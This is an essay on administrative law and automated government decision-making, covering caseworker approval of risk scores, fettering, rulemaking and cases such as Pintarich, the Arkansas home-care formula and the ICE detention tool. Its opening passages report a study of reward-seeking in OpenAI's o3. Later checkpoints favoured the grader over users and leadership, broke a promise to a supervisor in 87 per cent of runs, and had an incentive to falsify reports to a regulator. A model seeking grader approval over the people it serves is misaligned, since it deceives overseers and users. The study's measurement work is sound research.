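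These two results look identical as long as the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one experiment, one copy's documents said that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents said the opposite. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

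R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

R is the share of answers with a feature f, here double quotation marks. G_f means the documents say the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means they say the developer prefers the alternative. If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference. The researchers made the two preferences conflict because a model told only about the grader might assume that its users wanted the same thing.

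They put the preferences in training documents because models can recognise a test when a prompt states the preferences outright. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference and gave as its reason that graders would reward it.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a single training run. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more strongly whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities.

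A further experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. When, according to the documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, a late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time. When the documents reversed the two preferences, it did so 9 per cent of the time. The rates for an early version differed much less, at 40 and 24 per cent. The pattern was similar in a test where the model had an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

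Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests also followed the grader more. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on one feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points after the model learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The o3 results come from one training run without safety training, so they don't show how the released product behaved. Most of the tasks were short, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. Those other changes matter less when comparing early and late versions, because both were trained on the same kinds of documents.

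The graders in these experiments were not public officials, but an agency could put officials in a similar position by letting a vendor train a language model on whether caseworkers accept its drafts. If Mr Pratt accepts short, confident summaries and sends back those that mention Ms Doyle's debt to her brother, training will reward summaries that leave the debt out. His agreement rate would rise because the model had learned to omit the facts that used to make him hesitate.

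A refitted risk score can only repeat patterns in the recorded decisions, but the late version of o3 also changed its behaviour after training on documents about what its grader wanted. If a drafting model worked the same way, training it on a memo saying that managers wanted fewer hardship payments could change its drafts before any caseworker had rejected a draft proposing one.

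## Administrative law on who must exercise discretion

Mr Pratt still approves the refusal, no matter how the agency has edited or retrained its tool. If Ms Doyle goes to court, the judges will usually ask whether the official with the legal power to decide her claim really decided it. In judicial review, a court checks whether the official followed a fair procedure, stayed within the law and reached a result that a reasonable official could reach, not whether she deserved the supplement.

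Cobbe's *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019) found no clear understanding of how English administrative law would apply to machine learning. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) reported that courts had still not applied the principles of administrative law to automation bias. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, has since suggested how courts might do so in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024) and *AI and Public Law* (2025), but these are lectures and don't bind any court.

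### Delegation

If a statute gives a decision to a particular person, that person must not delegate it. Ministers have more freedom because, under the *Carltona* doctrine, named after a 1943 case, authorised officials in a department can exercise the minister's powers. Sales warns against assuming that this doctrine covers software. A statute that lets an official delegate a decision to another person might not let her delegate it to a machine.

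An agency with an approver can reply that Mr Pratt made the decision and the tool only advised him. Sales accepts that delegation may not be a significant issue when a person actively decides with AI as an aid. Officials may take advice as long as the adviser doesn't dictate the result, but a Home Secretary who rubber-stamps other people's advice has abdicated his power. On this view, the arrangement could be lawful if Mr Pratt can show that he exercised real oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data.

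Ms Doyle would therefore try to prove that he treated "refuse" as an instruction. A high agreement rate wouldn't be enough. Stronger evidence would be that managers had banned overrides, or that he approved claims faster than anyone could read them. Few claimants can expect to find evidence as clear as that in the case of the cancelled humanities grants, where the court had an email in which the agency's acting chair conceded that the decision wasn't his.

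This doctrine is less useful against the manager who set the cut-off, because she works for the same agency and may hold delegated powers of her own. It would be easier to use against a contractor who chose the cut-off, since a private company normally has no statutory power over benefit claims. Sales makes a related comparison with outsourcing, arguing that a public body that can't transfer a function to a private company shouldn't transfer it to an automated system either. The contractor would no doubt answer that it had only supplied a tool.

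### Fettering

An official with discretion can follow a general policy but must be willing to consider exceptions. If she refuses to consider them, she has unlawfully "fettered" her discretion. English courts accept even a firm policy if the authority is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A cut-off of 60 can be such a policy, so Mr Pratt may lawfully accept nearly every recommendation, provided he would depart from one for a good reason.

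Ms Doyle has to show that the official would not consider an exception. If she writes to the agency about the money she owes her brother and it replies only that she scored below 60, she has good evidence of fettering. Sales, citing the legal scholar Marion Oswald, says that officials must not refuse to consider relevant factors that the algorithm was not trained to consider. But if nothing about her case is unusual, the agency can answer that there was no exception to consider.

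The menu of recommendations could also fetter discretion. If the software doesn't let Mr Pratt pay Ms Doyle for three months and then review her case, the agency may have ruled out a lawful choice for all 10,000 claimants. Ms Doyle could then argue that the system itself fetters discretion, without proving anything about Mr Pratt's thinking.

Caseworkers can't simply ignore the cut-off either, because English courts value consistency. The UK Supreme Court has held that in some circumstances an applicant has a right to a decision under the authority's own policy. Sales thinks automated systems can help officials apply policies consistently but, drawing on Cobbe, suggests that courts may find them unsuitable where officials need to judge each case individually or make frequent exceptions. He thinks AI is currently poor at evaluative judgements, such as whether someone is "of good character".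 Whether a tenant's home is at "serious risk" seems partly evaluative too, although eviction records can inform the answer.

### Relevant considerations

Officials must consider the matters that a statute requires them to consider and disregard those it rules out. Kazim and Tomlinson describe how an approver who relies too heavily on software might break this rule. He might follow the recommendation and overlook other important facts. He might also use a score for a decision it wasn't designed to support, such as refusing claims based on a score meant only to decide which files to open first. Relying too heavily on software might also lead him to breach a separate duty to make reasonable inquiries.

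This may be Ms Doyle's easiest ground. If her file contains an eviction notice and the refusal letter states that her landlord has taken no action, she can argue that Mr Pratt ignored a relevant fact. As Kazim and Tomlinson point out, she doesn't have to prove that automation bias caused the mistake.

A claim that depended on the bias itself would be harder to win. Kazim and Tomlinson give the example of a triage system in which every case marked high risk ends in an adverse decision. A claimant would need detailed records of how officials responded to the ratings, which the agency may not collect or publish. Even complete records might not prove bias, because the high-risk cases may really have been weaker, as with Britain's old visa-streaming tool.

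Relevant considerations can also include facts about the tool. Again following Oswald, Sales wants courts to ask whether the official considered:

- whether the inputs have an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision
- how accurate the system is in live use
- how much weight to give to factors outside the algorithm
- how uncertain the causal relationship is between the inputs and the prediction.

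Mr Pratt could hardly consider these matters without knowing what the score predicts and how often the prediction is right. If courts adopted this proposal, agencies could no longer show approvers only a recommendation and rely on their signatures. Ms Doyle could make her case with the agency's training materials and the design of Mr Pratt's screen, which should be easier to obtain than proof of his state of mind.

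### Reasons

English public bodies have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions. A statute may impose one, and courts usually require reasons when a decision resembles a judge's or when fairness demands them. In one case about prison terms, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to show "how his mind is working". An approver who has accepted a recommendation without much thought may have little reasoning of their own to disclose.

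If the agency does owe Ms Doyle reasons, it might tell her that she scored 57 and needed 60. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025) treats it as an open question whether source code and training data can satisfy a duty to give reasons. They might explain her score, but not why a manager chose 60 or why Mr Pratt saw no reason to make an exception.

Courts dislike reasons that an official produces only after someone has sued, because the official may be inventing a better justification. Sales would be somewhat more willing to accept later reasons for automated decisions, since producing them when each decision is made could slow the system down. He would still examine them carefully, especially if the responsible official can't explain the result herself. That caution matters for proxy control because, without it, the agency's lawyers could supply Mr Pratt with reasons he never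 had.

In his 2024 lecture, Sales went further and proposed that if a public body can't explain how its system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and have a human official make it again. Ms Doyle would then need to show only that the system contributed to her refusal, and the agency would lose unless it could explain the system.

Ferrari Zumbini (2026) explains in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that French law is more specific. An authority must say in its decision that it used an algorithm, and a court will treat a decision without this statement as void. On request, the authority must also explain how far the algorithm contributed, what data it used, and which parameters and weights it applied to the person's situation. This explanation might show Ms Doyle that court filings counted for far more than arrears, though not necessarily who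 decided that they should.

Ferrari Zumbini suggests that an official who departs from an algorithm's output should explain why, while one who agrees can simply cite the algorithm's criteria. This would save time, but it would also give approvers a reason to agree, as the rules for Kentucky's bail judges and Allegheny County's hotline staff do.

### Whether an unread approval is a decision

All these grounds assume that somebody made a decision. The Federal Court of Australia considered what counts as a decision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to cancel the interest. A tax officer entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter that the officer didn't read before it went out. The letter said that the tax office would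 accept $839,115.43, including interest, if Pintarich paid by the end of January 2015.

Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had never decided to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only a very small part of it.

All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, but two ruled for the tax office. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) summarises their reasoning that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had decided to give Pintarich more time to pay, but had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases were unlikely to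 be very common. They also accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every legal issue. Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* notes that the High Court refused to hear an appeal.

Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when computers increasingly decide matters without human thought. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the outside world would understand it as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, officials could disown a letter by saying it didn't match what they had been thinking.

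Under the majority's test, Mr Pratt probably makes a decision if he reads "refuse" and agrees, however quickly. If he approves the recommendations on fifty claims with one click, without opening any of the claims, Ms Doyle could argue that nobody decided hers. She would have to prove what he did or didn't think about, and even if she won, her claim might only go back in the queue. A rule that requires real thought from officials can also hurt the people it seems to protect. The agency could use the same argument against a tenant whose payment Mr Pratt had approved without reading the file, much as the tax office used it against Pintarich.

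Neither approach identifies the person whose choice determined the outcome. The manager who set the cut-off reached a conclusion, but not about Ms Doyle. Under Kerr's approach, the refusal letter would count as a decision no matter who had shaped it.

A legislature can avoid the problem by specifying whose decision an automated decision is. Kerr cited an Australian statute on business names under which a computer's decision counts as the agency's own. Without such a statute, it is less certain whose decision it is. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, asked how different legal systems would treat a restaurant owner whose application for a pandemic grant ended at a web page saying that she was ineligible. The page gave no reasons, and she couldn't correct her application. National experts gave varied answers, but many started from the idea that the page itself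 could be a decision. If courts applied the majority's test in *Pintarich* literally, the page couldn't be a decision, because no official had considered her case.

### Rules that reserve discretion for people

Some legislatures have decided in advance when a computer may act alone. Ferrari Zumbini found large differences:

| Place | When a computer may decide alone |
| --- | --- |
| Germany | Only where the authority has no discretion or room for assessment |
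| Aragon (Spain) | Not where the decision requires subjective criteria |
| Italy | Never, since AI may only support a human decision |
| Netherlands | Largely up to each agency, within the rules for its sector |
| United Kingdom | Unless a specific rule or other legal duty prevents it, though a rigid system may fetter discretion |
| Estonia | Widely, but a person must step in if the algorithm can't protect values such as privacy or accuracy |

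Under Germany's 2017 rule, an agency couldn't let the tool refuse Ms Doyle by itself, because the hardship rule says that the agency "may" pay. But German law distinguishes fully automated acts from those that officials make with the help of automated equipment, and a refusal with a human approver seems to fall into the second category. The German rule would give Ms Doyle a human decision-maker but wouldn't limit who chose the target or the cut-off. If Mr Pratt accepted everything on his screen, she could argue that the process was fully automated in substance, but she would face much the same problems of proof as in England.

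German authorities must also consider any information the person concerned provides that the algorithm can't assess. Under that rule, the agency would have to consider Ms Doyle's debt to her brother, provided she told the agency about it.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, took a different approach in a 2019 case about an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools. According to Ferrari Zumbini, the court held that authorities could use algorithms even for discretionary decisions if they met requirements of transparency, participation and non-discrimination. The criteria had to be clear, the people affected had to be able to challenge them, and officials had to be able to correct the result.

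According to Ferrari Zumbini, Italian officials now exercise some of their discretion in advance, when they choose the parameters, weights and thresholds, and the rest when an official checks the individual result. This account describes Ms Doyle's case more accurately than the German rule does, because it treats the choice of 60 as an exercise of discretion rather than a technical detail. But a 2025 Italian law makes the human decision-maker solely responsible for decisions that involve AI. If courts apply that literally, Mr Pratt will be solely responsible for a decision based on a cut-off he didn't choose.

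### Whether courts can review the design

Some lawyers think existing doctrine can cover discretion exercised in designing a tool. Italian courts treat algorithms as administrative acts or documents and can order an authority to hand over the source code. Ferrari Zumbini sees a right emerging to challenge the algorithm as well as the individual decision, and compares it to challenging the general measure behind a decision. Kazim and Tomlinson think English law already has principles that seem capable of dealing with automation bias. English law also requires officials to use their powers for proper purposes. If a manager raised the cut-off to drive out tenants from a particular estate, her purpose would make the change unlawful however carefully Mr Pratt read each file.

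Others argue that courts will miss the most important choices if they review one decision at a time. Huggins (2021) argues that both legal doctrine and regulation must change for people to remain able to contest automated decisions. According to Huggins (2025), in *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making*, Yee-Fui Ng puts more emphasis on managers' own controls inside agencies in her book *Combatting the Code*, which compares Britain, Australia and the United States. Sales partly agrees, noting that English administrative law is mainly concerned with individual justice and that the Administrative Court has no formal procedure for jointly examining cases that involve the same algorithm.

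Raising the hardship tool's cut-off from 55 to 60 changes 640 payments into refusals. If both cut-offs are reasonable, perhaps none of the 640 tenants can prove that her refusal was unlawful, because an official could lawfully have decided each of these borderline cases either way. A court could correctly dismiss 640 separate claims without considering the choice of cut-off that led to the refusals.

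A claimant could challenge the cut-off directly, but in England she would face a demanding test. Sales explains that under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, judges ask whether officials can operate a policy lawfully. The policy fails if it is clear from the outset that its requirements will lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. The court rejected a looser test of systemic unfairness, partly because judges aren't well equipped for statistical exercises. The agency could answer that its policy is lawful because Mr Pratt can correct any bad recommendation. His approval might then protect the cut-off from review even if he rarely corrects one.

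The disagreement is partly about different kinds of choice. Existing doctrine can deal with a cut-off that nobody had authority to set, or that someone set for an improper purpose. It isn't meant to stop a manager from choosing one reasonable cut-off over another, even though that choice may affect hundreds of people. The first group is right about abuses of power, but much proxy control involves lawful choices. For those, parliament may be a better check than a court, as Bovens and Zouridis argued. Whether an agency must publish or consult on such a change is a separate legal question.

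Even an abuse of power is difficult to challenge if nobody outside the agency knows about it. *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025) reports that the British government has used at least 55 automated systems, many of them poorly understood. A claimant in England normally has at most three months to bring a case. The court usually relies on the authority's "duty of candour", a duty to explain the relevant facts honestly even when they damage its case, rather than ordering it to disclose documents. The paper proposes making audits of algorithms part of this duty.

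Sales would apply the duty before a claim begins and give claimants more time. If there were signs of wider problems with a system, he would also require the authority to explain how it works and what results it produces. These changes would help Ms Doyle more than a broader definition of fettering, since she can't challenge a phone call from the finance office if she doesn't know it happened. They would also give agencies a practical reason to record who changed a cut-off and why.

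Choosing a remedy after a successful challenge is also difficult, because the agency may have made thousands of similar decisions with the same system. Sales suggests that courts may have to give authorities time to repair a generally effective system instead of making them scrap it. Some tenants might then have to wait while the agency fixes a tool that the court has already found unlawful.

### Hybrid decisions as a legal category

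Lawyers in many European systems divide administrative acts into binding ones, where the law dictates the result, and discretionary ones. Ferrari Zumbini argues that this division is no longer enough and proposes a second classification into human, automated and hybrid decisions. A speeding fine that a camera system issues without human involvement is binding and automated. A decision by Mr Pratt on the tool's recommendation is discretionary and hybrid.

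Hybrid decisions would have their own safeguards. The authority would have to say which steps it had automated and who was responsible for each. Its reasons would cover both the calculation and anything the official had added. People could give information before the algorithm ran and speak to the official afterwards. In Ms Doyle's case, the record would have to show who was responsible for the cut-off and who approved the refusal.

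Ferrari Zumbini leaves open whether an algorithm's rejection is already a decision or only a step towards the official's. Ms Doyle could challenge the rejection at once if it is a decision, but would otherwise have to wait for Mr Pratt to approve it. The trial judge in *Pintarich* noted that Australian courts ordinarily don't review a step in an official's reasoning under the main federal statute on judicial review.

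The category of hybrid decisions is also very broad. Conticelli's second example is a local authority that consults an AI system before deciding whether to license a newspaper kiosk. The decision would be hybrid whether the official studied the system's opinion and rejected it or adopted it without reading the application. Conticelli therefore treats the AI's influence on the final decision as the important question.

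One of Ferrari Zumbini's examples suggests a way to keep the earlier choices with the officials who should make them. A city asks a company for software to plan its bus routes. Moving a stop by 900 metres might improve the network overall but make it worse for some residents. If the company delivers a single plan, its technicians have made that trade-off, perhaps without noticing. The city could instead ask for several plans that give different weights to cost, speed and coverage, and choose between them itself. Similarly, the hardship agency's technical team could show the minister how many tenants would receive the supplement with a cut-off of 50, 55 or 60, and what each option would cost. If a tenant later challenged the cut-off, the court would know to ask the minister for reasons.

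## Whether changing the tool counts as making a rule

Suppose the manager at Ms Doyle's agency raises the cut-off from 55 to 60. If the agency had put the same number in a regulation, US law would usually have required it to invite public comment first. The manager consults nobody, because the number is a software setting. Whether she may do this depends on whether changing the setting counts as making a rule.

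### Legislative rules and guidance

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs how US federal agencies make rules. Before an agency issues a legislative rule, which creates new rights or duties, it must publish a proposal, give the public time to comment, and respond to the main objections. Lawyers call this "notice and comment". An agency can skip it for rules about its own organisation and procedure, and for guidance, which includes policy statements about how the agency plans to use its discretion, and interpretive rules about what existing law means.

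An agency can't escape the requirement just by calling something guidance. In *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, Haim (2024) explains that courts ask whether a policy statement is binding, on its face or in how officials apply it, and whether it affects the public's rights or interests. They ask whether an interpretive rule clarifies the law or adds to it. A procedural rule may change how people present their cases, but it can't impose new substantive burdens. Haim admits that the line between legislative rules and guidance is unclear.

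The APA exempts matters relating to public benefits, so it might not cover Ms Doyle's supplement. But other statutes can still require an agency to consult, and states have their own rulemaking laws. Suppose one of these laws applies here and uses the same tests.

### A cut-off of 60

Courts can infer that a policy is binding from how rarely officials depart from it. Hellerstein (2020) lists several examples in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, a ruling on immigration detention in New York. In one, the Federal Communications Commission had applied a schedule of fines in more than 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only 8.

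A court that looked only at the override rate would underestimate how far the new cut-off binds the hardship agency's caseworkers. The agency could cite that rate as evidence of their independence, because they pay 60 of the 800 tenants who score between 55 and 59, or 7.5 per cent, against the new recommendation. But they would have paid 700 of these tenants under the old cut-off, and they now refuse 640 of those 700, or 91 per cent.

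Judges also disagree about who has to be bound for guidance to count as a rule. Under one view, which Haim traces to a 2015 appeals court ruling, *Texas v. United States*, guidance is a rule if it leaves front-line officials no real choice. Under another, an agency may bind its front-line staff through guidance as long as the agency as a whole can still change the result. The second view would let the manager order Mr Pratt to follow the cut-off, provided a senior official could approve exceptions or Ms Doyle could later contest the policy itself. If the reviewer who hears her appeal also has to apply 60, the agency can no longer change the result, and the cut-off is a rule under either view.

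The agency might argue that it has not taken away anyone's rights, because the statute provides only that it "may" pay. That argument is weak if courts also protect interests, since 640 tenants lose money they would otherwise have received.

The agency might also call 60 an interpretation of "serious risk", but *Hoctor v. US Department of Agriculture* (1996) is a problem for that argument. A regulation required dealers in dangerous animals to keep the animals in structurally sound enclosures, and an internal memo said this meant a fence eight feet high. The appeals court held that the department should have consulted the public, because nobody could derive the number eight from the words of the regulation. Nobody can derive 60 from "serious risk" either. But the fence rule bound the dealers directly, whereas the agency can say that its cut-off only advises Mr Pratt.

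### Software as a manager

Haim would give agencies considerable freedom here. In his view, much government software works like a staff manual or a supervisor. A risk score can guide every front-line official at once, so the agency doesn't have to review each decision afterwards. Software can also flag unusual decisions for a second look, remind officials of a relevant rule, or group similar claims so that officials can specialise. Agencies have long tried to do these things through memos, training and supervision, often without public consultation.

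Haim then considers how such software might fit each exception to notice and comment. A tool that flags tax returns for audit resembles a policy statement, because an investigator can look at the return and drop the matter. A tool that encodes the agency's existing standards may be an interpretive rule in another form. One that only sorts files or distributes work may count as procedure. Haim is also reluctant to say that a model creates a new standard by finding a new pattern in the data, because legislative rules seldom draw bright lines and officials were already using their judgement within them.

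Haim proposes full notice and comment when an algorithm decides a case outright or strongly dictates what front-line staff do. When the agency has a "robust and well-constructed override scheme", he thinks it doesn't need to consult. He still sees value in announcing a tool's purpose and general structure, and suggests that agencies would consult more willingly if doing so protected them from later lawsuits.

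His test depends on knowing whether overrides work in practice, and he concedes this is hard to predict and can change over time. His example of an obvious legislative rule is a system that alters people's liberty in immigration detention. Yet ICE could easily have described the override scheme for its detention tool as robust, even though officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain.

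Winning such a case may not help much either. A court that finds that an agency made a rule without consultation usually declares the rule non-binding and lets the agency try again. If Mr Pratt already relies on the score, telling him it is only advice may make no difference. Wisconsin's supreme court requires a warning about risk scores used in sentencing, but Haim cites an experiment that found the warning didn't reduce people's reliance on the machine's advice.

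### When an agency must follow its own rules

A claimant may have a better argument if the agency already has a regulation that leaves the decision to individual officials. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), a man sought to avoid deportation under regulations that gave an appeals board its own discretion over such requests. He alleged that before the board decided, the Attorney General had circulated a list of people to be deported that included his name. The US Supreme Court held that the Attorney General couldn't dictate the board's decision while those regulations were in force, and that the man should have a chance to prove his claim. Courts now cite the case for the wider principle that agencies must follow their own rules.

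This principle can apply to a cut-off even if notice and comment doesn't. If a regulation told caseworkers to judge each tenant's risk individually, an order to refuse everyone who scored below 60 would break it. The manager would have to change the regulation first. English law reaches a similar result by forbidding officials to fetter their discretion, but under *Accardi* Ms Doyle could point to the text of a regulation instead of proving that Mr Pratt had a closed mind.

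Haim would not apply the principle to the tool's outputs. Suppose a tenant scores 61 and Mr Pratt refuses her the money because she has just inherited a house. If the score counted as the agency's own rule, she could insist on being paid. Haim predicts that people would demand that the agency follow the algorithm whenever it favoured them and make an exception whenever it didn't. Courts would also give the score more weight than the agency intended.

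The APA separately protects officials who conduct formal, trial-like hearings, such as administrative law judges, from pressure by colleagues in the agency. Requiring one of these judges to consider a score might amount to such pressure. Haim thinks this argument would seldom succeed, partly because agency heads can already review these judges' decisions from scratch. He also notes that an agency could withhold the score until after the hearing. The protection would not cover Mr Pratt, who decides claims from a file.

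### Arkansas's home-care formula

Courts have considered a change of this kind in Arkansas, where the state pays for disabled people on low incomes to have help with daily tasks such as eating and washing. For about 17 years nurses set the number of hours, commonly up to 56 a week, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced the nurses' discretion with an algorithm that placed each person in a tier with a fixed number of hours. The people who sued said their hours had fallen by an average of 43 per cent (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*). Some reported going without food or staying in soiled clothes.

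The department had announced a new rule in late 2015, so the main dispute was whether it had told the public what the rule contained. Arkansas agencies must give at least 30 days' notice of a proposed rule. The claimants said the notice hadn't specifically mentioned the new method, while the department argued that it had substantially complied and that recipients knew about the change. In November 2017 the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the cuts because the claimants were likely to win on this point. The ruling wasn't final, but it suggests that an agency can't satisfy a duty to consult by announcing a programme while leaving out the formula that decides what people get.

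In his final ruling on 14 May 2018, trial judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted rules allowing it. Later that week a legislative committee approved an emergency rule that let the department keep using it, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports. Arkansas law allows emergency rules when an agency finds "imminent peril" to public health, safety or welfare, or when it must comply with federal law.

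Griffen blocked the emergency rule the following Monday. He reasoned that recipients would probably lose hours before anyone had considered their comments, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. He also held the department in contempt, but the Supreme Court of Arkansas overturned that finding by five votes to two and accepted the emergency rule as properly made, although the rule used the same method (Justia). By April 2019 the department had adopted another rule and Griffen had lifted his ban, so the court dismissed the appeal over the ban as moot in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

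The claimants had won time and some publicity. The duty to consult didn't limit how many hours the formula could cut, because the department could adopt the same formula again if it followed the right steps. Their case was also easier than Ms Doyle's would be, because the formula fixed the hours and no nurse could override it.

### The alleged no-release policy in New York

In *Velesaca v. Decker*, the case in which Hellerstein ruled, officials could still override the tool. ICE detainees claimed that the agency's New York office had quietly adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody. They had no document stating the policy, and ICE denied that it existed. ICE argued that its officials exercised individual discretion because a supervisor made the final decision in every case after using the risk tool.

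Hellerstein found in 2020 that the policy probably existed. He relied mainly on Hausman's figures, in which the office's release rate fell from around 40 per cent in 2013 and 2014 to 1 or 2 per cent in 2018 and 2019. ICE accepted that a blanket policy would conflict with immigration law and its own regulations, at least without notice and comment. The claimants were therefore likely to win under both the APA and *Accardi*.

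Evidence about the tool had a supporting role. The claimants pointed to ICE's removal of the bond and release recommendations. In its defence, ICE said that the tool now left more decisions to supervisors and that supervisors departed from its recommendations more often. Hellerstein replied that neither fact explained why refusals had soared. He didn't decide whether the edit to the tool was itself a rule, because he could infer the policy from the results.

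He ordered the office not to apply any policy or practice stricter than those it had used before 6 June 2017. The order didn't mention the tool, and more than eight months later the office was still using the edited version, according to Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues (2020), in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction*. They were the claimants' lawyers, but they quote an ICE official's sworn testimony that the office had added a worksheet for recording reasons and changed nothing else in its practices.

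Belsher and colleagues report that the edit apparently added 14 points to the score of anyone who had entered the country without inspection. Previously, only people who entered after 2014 got those points. Mr Silva, who crossed the border in 2006, would have gained 14 points with no change in his circumstances. ICE emailed its field offices that all the tool's recommendations would now comply with the president's executive orders. An email like that is useful evidence of a rule, because in it ICE gave a policy reason for the edit and did not claim that the new scores predict risk better.

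ICE settled the case in March 2022 and agreed to consider each person's release individually. The Bronx Defenders, one of the organisations that brought the case, says in its statement *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* that the lawyers went back to court in March 2025. Newsday reports that Hellerstein then found, again on the basis of statistics, that ICE was violating the settlement.

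Ms Doyle couldn't easily copy this approach. The New York figures changed so much that ICE had no plausible innocent explanation. If 640 more tenants out of 10,000 are refused, the refusal rate rises by 6.4 percentage points, and the agency could say that this year's claims were weaker. To show that the cut-off caused the increase, she would need to know when it changed.

### Code that misstates the law

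Software can also change a rule when nobody intends it to. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, describes how programmers coded more than 900 incorrect rules into a Colorado benefits system. One denied public health insurance to patients with breast and cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that the law didn't contain. The published rules stayed the same, and the public had no chance to comment on the different ones the software applied.

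Citron argued that programmers were in effect making policy without the safeguards of rulemaking. She urged agencies not to automate guidance that had never been through notice and comment. An official can depart from guidance when it doesn't fit a case, but software may apply it every time.

Haim is less worried as long as an official can override the software. The evidence on approvers supports this view in some settings and the more worried view in others. Kentucky's bail judges rejected a recommendation for release in more than half of the cases where it applied, so it worked much like guidance. ICE's recommendations to detain worked much more like a binding rule, although officers were legally just as free to reject them.

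### France and the Netherlands

European courts have more often asked whether anyone can explain the rule than whether the public had a say in it. In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council upheld, with a condition, a law that let public authorities make some decisions by algorithm alone. The authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked in their case. An authority therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

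An agency could still retrain its model if someone checked and approved the new version. The condition also covers only decisions based solely on an algorithm. It would probably not cover Ms Doyle's refusal, because Mr Pratt approved it, even if he never read her file.

Dutch courts have gone further on disclosure. In 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, considered software that officials used to decide on permits for farms and other projects. The software calculated how much nitrogen a project would deposit on protected nature areas. The court required the government to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software fully, in good time and without being asked, so that people could have them checked and challenge them. The Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a tax valuation of a house in 2018, holding that an authority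 must make its choices, data and assumptions open to checking when a decision results wholly or partly from an automated process.

The word "partly" would help Ms Doyle, because it covers a tool with a human approver. She could ask what the score predicts, which records it uses and why the cut-off is 60. But she would get the answers when she contested her own refusal, or when the agency published them. Neither ruling would have given her a say before the manager chose the cut-off.

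### Whether consultation would freeze corrections

An agency that had to consult on every update would have to leave known mistakes in place while it waited for comments. A court might also reject the update if the agency failed to answer a serious objection. Haim says that seeking comments on every version of a model that keeps adapting would "essentially be a death sentence". *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000* (2023) also says that software that keeps changing is unlikely to get through rulemaking. ICE quickly corrected its tool's legal error about fast-track deportation, and consultation could have delayed that correction.

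These are good reasons not to consult on thousands of model weights, but a cut-off is a single number, which an agency might change once a year. The hardship agency could publish the proposed cut-off and an estimate of how many tenants would lose the supplement, without releasing the rest of the model.

Outsiders may also find mistakes that officials have no reason to report. An immigration lawyer who could read the ICE tool's list of grounds for mandatory detention might have noticed at once that violating a protection order didn't belong on it.

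Consulting the public once can even save an agency work. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court approved a table that the Social Security Administration used to decide disability claims. Because the agency had adopted the table through notice and comment, it no longer had to argue the same general questions in every hearing. Claimants could still argue that the table didn't fit their circumstances. Haim doubts that an agency could describe a machine-learning model in as much detail as that table, but it could easily describe a cut-off that way.

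For frequent updates, testing may be more useful than consultation. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho 2020) proposes that agencies reserve a random set of cases for people to decide without the tool. Running each new version on such cases could show that an update would refuse more tenants, but not whether the agency should refuse more.

Agencies can also use emergency procedures when a correction is urgent. The Arkansas case shows the risk of this, because the department used an emergency procedure to keep the formula that a judge had just stopped.

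### Telling a correction from a policy change

An agency that consults on policy changes but not on technical corrections needs a way to tell them apart. The move from 55 to 60 can be compared with a bug fix. Suppose the agency's published guide says that the score counts the months of rent a tenant still owes, but the code also counts months she has since repaid. When a programmer corrects the code, some scores fall and 900 recommendations change from "pay" to "refuse".

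| Question | Cut-off moves from 55 to 60 | Programmer fixes the arrears bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many recommendations change? | 800 | 900 |
| What does someone edit? | A setting | The code |
| Does the edit match an existing published standard? | No | Yes |
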